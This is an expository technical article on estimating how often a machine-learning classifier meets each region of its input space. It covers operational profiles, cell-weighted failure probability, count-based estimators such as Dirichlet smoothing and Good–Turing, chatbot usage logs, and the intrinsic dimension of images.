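# Estimating how often a machine-learning system meets each region of its input space

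## The operational profile, input cells and the failure probability per demand

Engineers describe the reliability of many systems by the probability that the system fails the next time it has to act. A standard example is the shutdown software of a nuclear reactor, which has to act only when something goes wrong in the plant. The same measure applies to a classifier, a machine-learning program that assigns a label to each input. Each input it has to label is a *demand*, a wrong label is a failure, and the failure probability per demand is the probability that it labels the next input wrongly.

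A classifier's failure probability per demand depends on where in the input space it fails and how often real inputs fall there. Some reliability models estimate these two separately. The assessor divides the input space into small non-overlapping regions, or *cells*, estimates how often the classifier fails in each, and adds up the results, weighting each cell by the probability that a demand falls in it. Estimating the weights is almost routine with two input dimensions, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and for images it exceeds any number of demands that anyone could record.

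### Demands and the operational profile

The practice of writing down how often each kind of demand occurs took shape in telephone software. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993), the standard account by John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories, defined the *operational profile* as a quantitative characterisation of how a system will be used. The profile was meant to let developers test each function in proportion to its use, so that if a deadline cut testing short, the most-used functions would still have had the most tests.

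*More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Musa, 2006) describes Musa's teaching example, a call-forwarding product named Fone Follower. Subscribers enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the product forwards their voice and fax calls there. A voice call that doesn't get through goes to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail. Musa (1999) drew up a profile that gives each operation a probability, such as 0.18 for an answered voice call to a subscriber without a pager, 0.17 for the same call unanswered, and 0.15 for a fax call.

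This kind of profile covers a fairly short list of operations. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) instead assign a probability to every input the software could receive. They define "input" to include everything that affects the software's behaviour, including its internal state, so that the same input always produces the same output. This definition makes input spaces large even for conventional software. For example, a control program that reads two variables in each of 100 successive frames has a 200-dimensional input space.

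A deterministic program always fails on the same inputs, so on this definition the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. The same program can therefore be more reliable for one user than for another. Strigini and Littlewood mention operating systems, whose operational profiles differ dramatically between users, so the reliability those users see differs too.

Counting bugs is a poor substitute for knowing the operational profile, because bugs differ widely in how often they cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

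A test result also depends on the operational profile. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calculates how a worst-case bound on the failure probability changes when testers and users exercise the code differently. One toy program has three segments of ten lines each: an opening segment that always runs, followed by one of two branches. If tests take one branch 99% of the time and users split evenly between the two, the bound rises about 17-fold, with no change to the code. In the opposite case, with even testing and uneven use, the bound does not change. Bishop has to assume that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs, and concedes that this is open to challenge.

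In a more recent example from Zhao, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If each wrong answer counts as a failure, the same model has a weighted average failure rate of about 13% for a hypothetical user who brings nine tasks of the easier kind for each one of the harder kind, and about 41% for a hypothetical user with the opposite mix.

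### The failure probability as an integral

Let $x$ be an input, $X$ the input space, and $I(x)$ an indicator that equals 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $f(x)$ be the density of the operational profile at $x$. The failure probability per demand is then

$$\lambda = \int_X I(x)\, f(x)\, dx .$$

$\lambda$ is the probability that the classifier gets a demand wrong when the demand is drawn at random from the profile. Equivalently, it is the share of failures in an endless run of independent demands. Software engineers call it the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the probability of misclassification per input (pmi).

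The function $f$ is a probability *density*, not a probability. If inputs vary continuously, the chance that the next demand equals one exact point is zero. The value $f(x)$ is the probability per unit of volume near $x$, so multiplying it by the volume of a small region around $x$ gives approximately the probability that a demand falls in that region. If the inputs come from a discrete list, a probability *mass* function replaces $f$ and gives each input its own probability, and the integral becomes a sum. Zhao and colleagues' paper and its longer sequel, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), both describe the profile's value at $x$ as the probability that $x$ comes next. That is true only of a mass function, though each paper draws the distinction in a footnote.

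Probability density values can exceed 1, and they depend on the units. For example, if the pixel values of 28 by 28 greyscale images are treated as continuous, rescaling them from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 multiplies every density value by $255^{784}$, or roughly $10^{1887}$, but leaves the probability of each region unchanged. A density value therefore means little until it is multiplied by a volume or compared with another density in the same units.

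### From the integral to cells

Now cut $X$ into $m$ cells $c_1, \dots, c_m$ that cover it without overlapping. The *cell probability* $p_i$ is the probability that the next demand falls in cell $i$:

$$p_i = \int_{c_i} f(x)\, dx .$$

If the cell is small, $p_i$ is close to the density at its centre times its volume. The integral for $\lambda$ splits into one integral per cell. Multiply and divide each of these by $p_i$ (a cell with $p_i = 0$ contributes nothing and can drop out):

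$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \int_{c_i} I(x)\, f(x)\, dx = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \int_{c_i} I(x)\, \frac{f(x)}{p_i}\, dx = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \lambda_i .$$

The ratio $f(x)/p_i$ is the density of demands given that they fall in cell $i$, so the last integral is the probability of failure given that the demand falls in that cell, or the *cell failure probability* $\lambda_i$. Zhao and colleagues call $p_i$ the "pooled OP" of the cell and $\lambda_i$ its "unastuteness". The derivation is exact and holds for any partition. All the error comes from estimating $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$.

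An example with two cells, daylight and night, shows the effect of the weights. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier mislabels one daylight image in a thousand and one night image in twenty, and two operators install the same classifier.

| | Daylight cell | Night cell | Failure probability per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell failure probability $\lambda_i$ | 0.001 | 0.05 | |
| $p_i$ for a daytime delivery fleet | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00345 |
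| $p_i$ for a night bus company | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0402 |

For the delivery fleet, $\lambda = 0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.00345$, or one failure in about 290 images. The bus company's failure probability is nearly twelve times as high, at about one in 25. Even for the delivery fleet, the night cell accounts for over 70% of the failure probability but only 5% of the demands, so a cell can't be ignored just because it is rarely visited.

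Using an unweighted average doesn't avoid the problem either. The unweighted average of the two cell figures is 0.0255, which is correct for an operator whose demands split evenly between day and night, but not for either operator above. Dong and colleagues report an unweighted average alongside their weighted results and note that the two agree when the profile is flat.

A real assessment uses cells far smaller than "daylight" and "night", so that all the inputs in a cell can be assumed to share one correct label. One way to estimate $\lambda_i$ is to draw random inputs from the cell, run the classifier on them and take the share it gets wrong, with more sophisticated sampling schemes where failures are rare. Another is formal verification, a computation that proves the classifier makes no mistake anywhere in some region. The proved region is usually smaller than the cell, and the assessor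 can conservatively count the rest of the cell as failing. Both methods require the correct labels of inputs that nobody has labelled. Zhao and colleagues infer these labels from an observation that, in common image datasets, images with different correct labels lie at least some distance $2r$ apart. If so, a cell of radius less than $r$ has a single correct label, which one labelled example is enough to determine. The assessor can only estimate $r$ from the data at hand. If the estimate is off and a cell turns out to contain two labels, the model sets that cell's $\lambda_i$ to 1.

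### The Zhao reliability model and its assumptions

Zhao and colleagues published the main model that uses weights of this kind, and Dong and colleagues extended it to larger inputs and to underwater and ground robots. To apply it, the assessor partitions the input space, estimates each $p_i$ by fitting a density to a dataset, estimates each $\lambda_i$ by testing inside the cell, and combines the two sets of estimates.

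The failure probability per demand, $\lambda$, can also be estimated without cells, by collecting labelled demands from operation and counting the failures. Ordinary accuracy testing does this when the test set happens to match operation. Zhao and colleagues object to the sample size this requires. After $n$ independent demands without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on $\lambda$ is about $3/n$, so supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 labelled demands with no failures. In the cell model, each example's label is also applied to nearby inputs, so the assessor can run as many tests there as the computing budget allows.

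Since both sets of numbers are estimates, the model carries a mean and a variance for each. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the mean and $\mathbb{V}$ for the variance, which measures how uncertain an estimate is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}[p_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]$$

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[p_i] + \mathbb{E}[p_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[p_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] \Big)$$

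From these the assessor can derive an upper confidence bound on $\lambda$.

Three of the model's assumptions concern the weights. The most doubtful is that the dataset follows the operational profile, as if someone had drawn it at random from future use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. People who collect training data usually balance it across the classes, because they want the classifier to do well on all of them and often don't yet know how users will behave. A density fitted to balanced data therefore reflects the collectors' choices rather than future use. This assumption is also the easiest to relax, because the assessor doesn't have to fit the density to the training set.

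The model further assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell. Without this assumption, $\lambda_i$ also depends on the operational profile, which determines how demands are distributed inside the cell. With it, $\lambda_i$ is the fraction of the cell's volume on which the classifier fails. This is a property of the classifier alone, so only the $p_i$ depend on the profile.

Software engineers used the same approach before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, Hamlet, Mason and Woit wanted the makers of software components to publish failure rates that any buyer could use. The maker tests a component separately in each of several subdomains without knowing the profile. The buyer later supplies weights $h_i$ and computes the reliability as $R = \sum h_i (1 - f_i)$, where $f_i$ is the failure rate in subdomain $i$. This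 is the cell formula, written for the probability of success instead of failure.

The two groups justify uniformity differently, though. In Hamlet and colleagues' worked example, a subdomain can be as broad as "all negative integers". They argue that people who struggle to estimate even the subdomain weights cannot know how inputs are distributed within each subdomain, so no other choice can be justified. Zhao and colleagues argue that their cells are small enough that inputs within one should differ only by noise. This seems the better argument, but it is an empirical conjecture that could be wrong. Lighting, for instance, may have its own distribution within a cell, and Zhao and colleagues accept that a safety case would have to justify the assumption of uniformity.

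The remaining assumption is that the estimates of every $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are all independent. For the mean, it is enough that the errors in $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are uncorrelated within each cell. The variance formula also leaves out every covariance between cells, which can't be strictly right because the weights must sum to one. Zhao and colleagues assume independence largely to keep the mathematics tractable and admit that it is hard to justify in practice.

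### Re-estimating the weights when use changes

Labels are expensive, but the cell model needs them only to estimate the $\lambda_i$. Estimating the $p_i$ requires knowing only which inputs arrive and how often. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the density to a separate operational dataset of unlabelled inputs, which might come from records of earlier applications or from simulation, with experts adjusting the proportions. They also propose updating the density from incoming data while the system runs, and pairing it with a detector for sudden changes in use.

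Suppose the delivery fleet in the example above sells its vehicles to the bus company. The new owner logs a few weeks of images, finds that 80% of them fall in the night cell, and revises the failure probability from 0.00345 to 0.0402 without labelling an image or rerunning a test. The revision is valid as long as nobody has retrained the classifier and the distribution of inputs within each cell has not changed. The second condition is doubtful with cells this coarse, because images from a lit bus route at night differ from those from a country road at night. This is another reason to use small cells.

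With only two cells, the bus company could count the images in each. But the two-dimensional example that accompanies the Zhao model has 62,500 cells, and an image space has far more, so most cells would have a count of zero. A fitted density extrapolates from nearby data, so it has a value at every point, including points in cells where no demand has yet been observed.

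## Counting field demands in each cell

The assessor can count demands instead of fitting a density, provided that logged demands far outnumber cells and the log resembles future use. If $n_i$ of the $n$ logged demands fall in cell $i$, the share $\hat p_i = n_i/n$ estimates the cell probability $p_i$. This estimate needs no assumption about how use varies between neighbouring cells.

### The error in a raw share

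Suppose the logged demands are independent and all come from the operational profile. Each one is then like a roll of a loaded die with one face per cell, and the counts follow a multinomial distribution. A single demand adds 1 to the count of cell $i$ with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging over $n$ independent demands keeps the mean and divides the variance by $n$:

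$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_i] = p_i, \qquad \mathbb{V}[\hat p_i] = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_i, \hat p_j) = -\frac{p_i p_j}{n}.$$

The raw share is therefore right on average. Its standard error, the square root of the variance, is about 0.015 for a cell that receives 31% of 1,000 demands. Rare cells have smaller standard errors, but much larger ones relative to their share. This relative error is roughly one over the square root of the expected count, so it is 10% for a cell with an expected count of 100 and 50% for a cell with an expected count of four.

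The covariance is negative because one demand can't fall in two cells. A log with too many rainy days must have too few days of other kinds. If every cell had the same failure probability, errors in the weights would therefore cancel exactly. Zhao and colleagues' variance formula would still give some variance from the weights, because it leaves out the covariances.

### How many demands a log needs

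The sum of the absolute errors, $\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|$, measures the error in a whole set of shares. Half of this sum is the *total variation distance* between the estimated and the true profile. This distance is also the largest error in the estimated probability of any group of cells.

Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives a short proof that bounds the expected error. The average absolute error in one cell is at most its standard error, which is at most $\sqrt{p_i/n}$. Adding these up gives $\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}$ divided by $\sqrt n$. The square roots of $K$ probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt K$, and they reach this value when every cell is equally likely. Hence, for $K$ cells,

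$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |\hat p_i - p_i| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_i} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} .$$

The two-dimensional example has 62,500 cells, so a bound of 0.1 requires $62{,}500/0.1^2$, or about 6 million, demands. That is 100 demands per cell, and halving the bound would require 400 per cell.

The bound is fairly close to the true worst case. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss*, show that as the log grows, the worst-case error settles at about 0.8 times the bound. If users spread their demands evenly over the 62,500 cells, the assessor would still need about 4 million demands. Canonne also shows that the actual error almost always stays close to its average, because replacing one demand in the log changes the total variation distance by at most $1/n$. With 6.25 million demands, the chance that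 the summed error exceeds 0.101 is less than 5%.

Han and colleagues prove that if the number of demands grows more slowly than the number of cells, no estimator gets close to the truth for every possible profile. A better formula for turning counts into probabilities therefore wouldn't help much. Getting around this limit requires an assumption about the profile, for example that neighbouring cells have similar probabilities.

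Real use is often concentrated in a few cells, though, which makes the middle expression in the formula much smaller than $\sqrt{K/n}$. Suppose 99% of demands are spread evenly over 625 of the 62,500 cells, and 1% are spread evenly over the rest. The square roots then add up to about 50 instead of 250, and about 250,000 demands are enough for the same bound of 0.1. The assessor doesn't know the true probabilities, but *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) shows that a similar sum, computed from the observed shares, can be used to bound the error. An assessor can therefore use the log to check whether the profile is concentrated enough for counting to work.

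### Five cells, one of them empty

Suppose the delivery fleet with the traffic-sign classifier logs 1,000 independent images and sorts them by light and weather into five coarse cells. None of the images shows snow.

| Cell | Count | Raw share | Standard error | Share after adding one to each count | Imprecise Dirichlet interval, $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 620 | 0.620 | 0.015 | 0.618 | 0.619 to 0.621 |
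| Rainy day | 310 | 0.310 | 0.015 | 0.309 | 0.309 to 0.311 |
| Dry night | 65 | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.066 | 0.065 to 0.067 |
| Rainy night | 5 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 to 0.007 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 to 0.002 |

The raw share for snow is zero, and so is its estimated standard error. Even if one image in 1,000 shows snow, a log of this length has a 37% chance of containing none. Using zero as the probability of snow removes the snow cell from the failure probability, however badly the classifier reads snowy signs.

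The oldest remedy, due to Laplace, is to add one to every count before computing the shares, so that snow gets 1/1,005. This is a special case of *Dirichlet smoothing*. Before looking at the log, the assessor chooses an expected share $t_i$ for each cell and a weight $s$, the number of demands that this prior expectation is worth. The Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to one, then gives the estimate

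$$\frac{n_i + s\,t_i}{n+s},$$

which is an average of the raw share and the prior share with weights $n$ and $s$. Adding one to each count amounts to expecting equal shares, $t_i = 1/K$, and giving that expectation the weight of $K$ demands.

Equal shares depend on how one groups the events, as Hutter (2009) points out in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, so they are not neutral. If the fleet divides snow into ten cells, for light snow, wet snow and so on, each gets an estimated probability of 1/1,014, and the total for snow rises from 0.1% to 1% with no new images.

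Statistician Peter Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* removes the need to choose the prior shares. It fixes $s$ but allows every possible set of $t_i$. Each $t_i$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the estimate for cell $i$ ranges from $n_i/(n+s)$ to $(n_i+s)/(n+s)$. With $s = 2$, the estimate for snow ranges from 0 to 2/1,002, or about 0.002, however finely one divides snow. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes this interval for the profile of systems that combine several language models, but its own case study uses a declared profile of 20% and 80% instead of one estimated from a log.

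These intervals cover only the disagreement between priors. They are not confidence intervals, and the assessor has to add the sampling error separately. Every interval has the same width, $s/(n+s)$, which is 0.002 here, while the standard error for dry days is 0.015, so the true share of dry days could easily be 0.60 or 0.64. Even for snow, the usual 95% upper confidence bound of $3/n$ is 0.003, which is above the top of the interval.

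The choice of $s$ also matters most where the count is zero. According to Hutter, Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, used $s = 2$ to estimate how often several of four redundant components fail together, and found it a very poor choice. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. Engineers had expected three-component failures to make up 1.5% of the total. With $s = 2$, the estimate for these failures dropped below 0.1% after only 36 observations, which they consider much too fast. Adding one to each count instead gave 2.5%.

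They recommend a range for $s$ instead of a single value, with 1 to 10 as a reasonable choice for their example. They also offer a way to set the upper end. For the fleet, the assessor would ask how many snow-free images it should take to halve the highest probability of snow that seemed plausible beforehand. If the answer is 10, the snow interval in the table widens to between 0 and 0.01. Using a range makes it clear that the choice of $s$ is arbitrary, which is probably as much as one can expect when the count is zero.

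### Smoothing with a million cells

With five cells, adding one to each count hardly changes the shares. But suppose the partition has a million cells and the same 1,000 demands fall in the same four of them. The smoothed counts add up to 1,001,000, of which the 999,996 unseen cells hold one each. So 99.9% of the estimated probability goes to cells with no observed demands, and the busiest cell's share drops from 62% to 0.06%. The log then has almost no effect on the estimated failure probability per demand, which is very nearly the unweighted average over all the cells.

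Adding one half to each count instead of one still leaves 99.8% of the probability in unseen cells when there are a million cells. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) mentions one half, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, as a common alternative to one, and describes the constant as controlling where the estimate falls between the raw shares and equal shares. The guarantees for these estimators don't cover the million-cell case. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (2020) proves an error bound for adding one that grows a little faster than the number of cells, so the bound is informative only when there are many more demands than cells.

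The assessor could instead fix the total weight at $s = 1$ and add a millionth to each count. All the unseen cells together then get 0.1%, which is sensible if the 1,000 demands fell in four cells. But if they fell in 1,000 different cells, the next demand will very probably fall in a new cell too, and the estimate for unseen cells is still 0.1%. The imprecise Dirichlet model is hardly better. Its estimate doesn't depend on how the cells are grouped, so it treats all the unseen cells as one cell with a count of zero, and with $s = 2$ it gives them at most 0.2% in total. That property was attractive for snow, but it makes the upper bound far too low here, and image spaces have far more than a million cells.

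### What goes wrong in field logs

So far the demands have been independent draws from the profile. Field logs rarely provide that, and a larger log doesn't necessarily help.

The assessor first has to decide what counts as one demand. Zhao gives as examples an image for a classifier, a trip for an autonomous vehicle, and a whole billing dispute for a customer-support chatbot, which may take several messages. This choice changes the weights. Suppose someone has one 30-message conversation about code and ten one-message conversations asking for a translation. Coding accounts for 75% of the messages but only 9% of the conversations.

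The definition must also cover what the system carries over from one demand to the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, assume that every task starts in a fresh session without memory of earlier tasks, so they exclude long agentic workflows. If a system does remember, the "input" may have to include everything since the last reset, which leaves fewer demands to count and many more cells to put them in.

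Video produces many nearly identical demands. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 frames cover about 33 seconds of driving, and all of them may show the same wet street. A standard correction for clustered samples multiplies the variance of a share by $1 + (g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the number of frames in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames in the same group (here, in whether they fall in a given cell). For 1,000 frames from 20 trips, 50 per trip, with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 25.5. The log is then equivalent to about 39 independent frames, and the standard error for rainy days is 0.07 instead of 0.015.

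Deleting the near-duplicates can make the shares wrong. If a demand is one frame, a vehicle that waits at a red light for a minute faces 1,800 almost identical demands, and all of them belong in the profile. It's safer to keep every frame when computing the shares and to use the number of trips when computing their error.

Repeated tests raise the same problem. In a case study, Tunctürk and colleagues had three language models read the hazard statements of nine chemical substances from the European Chemicals Agency's pages, with each model reading each substance's statements ten times. Three calls failed for technical reasons, leaving 267 results. They put the effective sample size between 9 and 267, and acknowledge that their analysis treats every run as independent.

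They also had difficulty with the cells. They had sorted the substances by whether the agency lists one hazard statement or several. In operation nobody knows this until the system has answered correctly, so a log of incoming requests can't be sorted that way. They suggest using a visible property such as molecular size instead, because the assessor needs cells that can be recognised from the input alone.

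People or software that sort demands into cells will sometimes choose the wrong one. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) proves that if any cell can be mistaken for any other, however rarely, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives every cell's probability an interval from 0 to 1, no matter how many demands the log contains. This happens because the model includes every prior, even that of someone almost certain that it always snows, who would take each of the 1,000 snow-free records for a sorting error.

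In practice, only extreme priors push the estimate to the upper end of the interval. Piatti and colleagues give an example with two categories, 35 observations and a 20% error rate. The estimate for the first category falls to 0 as its prior share does. As the share rises, the estimate appears to peak at about 0.34, and it climbs to 1 only when the share is within 0.00001 of 1. An assessor who rules out such extreme priors by setting limits on the prior shares gets an informative upper limit again.

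Logs can also be selective. A vehicle that uploads images only after hard braking will over-record dangerous situations. Privacy rules may remove some kinds of demand more often than others, for instance if an operator deletes all conversations about health. An operator launching a new product may have only the log of an earlier one, with different users and features. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce these errors, but reweighting sometimes can if the assessor knows how the log differs from future use.

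### Two logs of chatbot use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) may contain the most detailed public log for a current system. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model sorted each conversation by purpose, manner of use, and topic, using 24 topics that OpenAI had defined. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, and the rest divided about equally between work and coursework. Someone assessing a chatbot for similar users could use these shares as cell probabilities.

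If the conversations were independent, the bound on the summed error for 24 topics would be $\sqrt{24/202{,}590}$, or about 0.01. But conversations by the same person resemble each other, and some people talk to ChatGPT far more than others. A quarter of the participants had at most 15 conversations and half had at most 60, so the less active half contributed at most 12% of the log. At the other extreme, where each person counts as one observation, the bound is $\sqrt{24/1{,}252}$, or about 0.14. The appropriate bound is between these two values and depends on whether the profile should describe the next conversation or the typical user.

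The makeup of the sample probably matters more than either figure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through Clickworker, a platform for paid online micro-tasks. Two thirds of the participants are men, many are students, and fewer hold office jobs than in the general population, so work is probably under-represented. People who use AI through WhatsApp, a search engine or Google's Gemini are missing. A script also removed names and contact details before upload, so the stored text differs slightly from what the system received. This should hardly affect the topic counts but would matter for finer cells.

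Use also changed during the three years of logging. The share of conversations in which people express themselves, rather than ask for information or delegate a task, rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. A three-year average would therefore underestimate this share for next month's users. Counting only recent months would help but leave a smaller sample. Zhao recommends that a profile include a date, a list of the groups it covers poorly, and conditions that trigger an update.

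Another limitation is that a single category can combine very different questions. OpenAI's topic "Practical Guidance" includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice, and there is little reason to expect a chatbot to fail equally often on both. Outside researchers can re-sort donated conversations into their own cells. The usage reports of OpenAI and Anthropic cover far more users, but they contain only summary figures for fixed categories, so nobody outside the companies can recount the conversations using different categories.

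*ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that users of five chatbots chose to share publicly, and sorts requests into seven categories such as writing, technical help and seeking information. One of its analyses covers 101,989 conversations with ChatGPT, 17,297 with Perplexity and 946 with Claude. These counts depend on how often people share conversations as well as how often they have them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that earlier collections of this type lean towards technical users. People may also be less willing to share a conversation about a medical worry than one that produced working code, in which case the log would underweight the medical cell.

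## Why most cells are empty, and what coarser cells and factorised counts recover

The chatbot logs sort many thousands of conversations into a few dozen categories at most. Image classifiers have far more cells, because the Zhao model divides up the range of every pixel. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 greyscale pixels per image, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues use cells with a side of 0.3 for it, which gives $(1/0.3)^{784}$, or about $10^{410}$, cells. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image, so a side of 0.1 gives $10^{3072}$ cells. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets contain 60,000 and 50,000 images respectively.

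Dong and colleagues call these sizes radii. In their two-dimensional example the radius equals the side of the cell, and the counts above assume the same for images. If the radius is half the side instead, the counts drop to about $10^{174}$ and $10^{2147}$, which makes no practical difference.

Most cells stay empty even with a coarser grid or a longer log. Splitting each MNIST pixel's range into two intervals, dark and light, still gives $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, cells. A billion cameras running at 30 frames a second for a century would record only about $10^{20}$ images. With cells of side 0.3, the 60,000 training images are enough for one image per cell in about nine dimensions, and MNIST has 784.

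### Cells that will fill and cells that never will

Dong and colleagues point out that some empty cells will receive a demand as operation continues, but most will stay empty forever. Only a few cells this small contain a physically plausible image rather than something like television static, and fewer still contain one that could occur in a given application, such as reading postcodes.

A cell that can't receive a demand has $p_i = 0$ and adds nothing to the failure probability per demand, however badly the classifier handles static. The figure of $10^{410}$ is therefore less alarming than it looks. But a cell full of static and a cell that will receive a postcode tomorrow both have a count of zero in a log. For simplicity, Dong and colleagues don't distinguish between them in their model.

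Treating all empty cells alike distorts the estimate. Adding a constant to every count gives nearly all the probability to static, while giving every empty cell a probability of zero leaves out all the new images that the classifier is about to meet. Failures on those new images are also the hardest to measure. For an empty cell, Dong and colleagues take the correct label to be the one that the classifier most often gives to random inputs from the cell, so if the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, its estimated failure probability there is zero.

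A cell can also contain a plausible image and still have almost no chance of receiving an input. Suppose a camera photographs the same motionless scene twice, and sensor noise shifts each of the 3,072 values independently, with a standard deviation of 1% of the range. With ten intervals per value, each value has about an 11% chance of landing in a different interval the second time. The chance that every value stays in its original interval is about $10^{-160}$, so a grid in pixel space almost certainly puts the two photographs in different cells.

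### How much probability the empty cells hold

Counts don't reveal which empty cells will fill, but they do allow an estimate of the total probability of all the empty cells together. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $N_1$ is the number of cells that contain exactly one of the $n$ logged demands, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next demand falls in an empty cell is

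$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a traffic-sign log has 12 images: five stop signs, three speed limits, two give-way signs, one roundabout and one level crossing. Two of the images are alone in their cells, so the estimate is 2/12, or about 17%. This works because each image can be treated in turn as a new one and compared with the other eleven. Ten of the images share a cell with at least one other, but the roundabout and the level crossing would each fall in a cell that the other eleven had left empty.

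The same argument works for the averages. The chance that a given demand falls in cell $i$ and that the other $n-1$ demands all miss this cell is $p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over the cells gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which is exactly the expected probability of the empty cells after $n-1$ independent demands. The assessor wants the figure after $n$ demands. That is slightly smaller, but the difference is never more than $1/n$.

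Smoothing with a fixed total weight gave the unseen cells the same share whether 1,000 demands fell in four busy cells or in 1,000 different ones. The Good–Turing estimate of that share is 0 for the first log and 1 for the second, but it is not an upper bound. The delivery fleet's log of 1,000 images in five cells has no cell with exactly one image, so the estimate for snow is 0, and the 95% bound of $3/n$ is still safer to use.

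If each of the 60,000 MNIST images has a cell to itself, then $N_1 = n$ and the estimate is 1. The true figure must be slightly lower, because the occupied cells have some probability, which can be roughly bounded. The images form about 1.8 billion pairs, and if no pair shares a cell, the chance that two random demands share one is probably no more than 3 in 1.8 billion. A new demand has 60,000 chances to match a logged one, so the probability that it falls in any occupied cell is at most about 1 in 10,000. The raw shares of the occupied cells add up to 1, so they are wrong about almost the entire profile, even though each share is right on average.

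When the data is video and the cells are coarse enough for successive frames to share one, hardly any frame is alone in its cell. The estimate is then close to 0 even if every new trip goes through unfamiliar streets. It is better to leave out one whole trip at a time and calculate the share of its frames that fall in cells no other trip visited.

### The intrinsic dimension of images

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. A handwritten 1 can be longer, thicker or more slanted, and each of these changes alters many pixels at once. The *intrinsic dimension* of data is the number of independent ways it can vary around a given example. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it sits in three-dimensional space. If images lie on or near such a surface, demands can only reach the cells on or near it.

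The usual way to measure intrinsic dimension is from distances between neighbours. On a surface of dimension $d$, the number of data points within a distance $R$ of a given point grows roughly as $R^d$. If doubling the distance takes in eight times as many points, the dimension is about three. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a maximum-likelihood version of this idea. With $T_j(x)$ as the distance from image $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the inverse of the estimate at $x$ is the logarithm of the distance to the $k$-th neighbour minus the average logarithm for the closer ones,

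$$\frac{1}{\hat d(x)} = \ln T_k(x) - \frac{\ln T_1(x) + \dots + \ln T_{k-1}(x)}{k-1},$$

and they averaged these inverses over all images. With between 3 and 20 neighbours, they obtained 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs with a network that turns 128 numbers into an image. When they held all but ten of the numbers fixed, the estimates came out close to ten.

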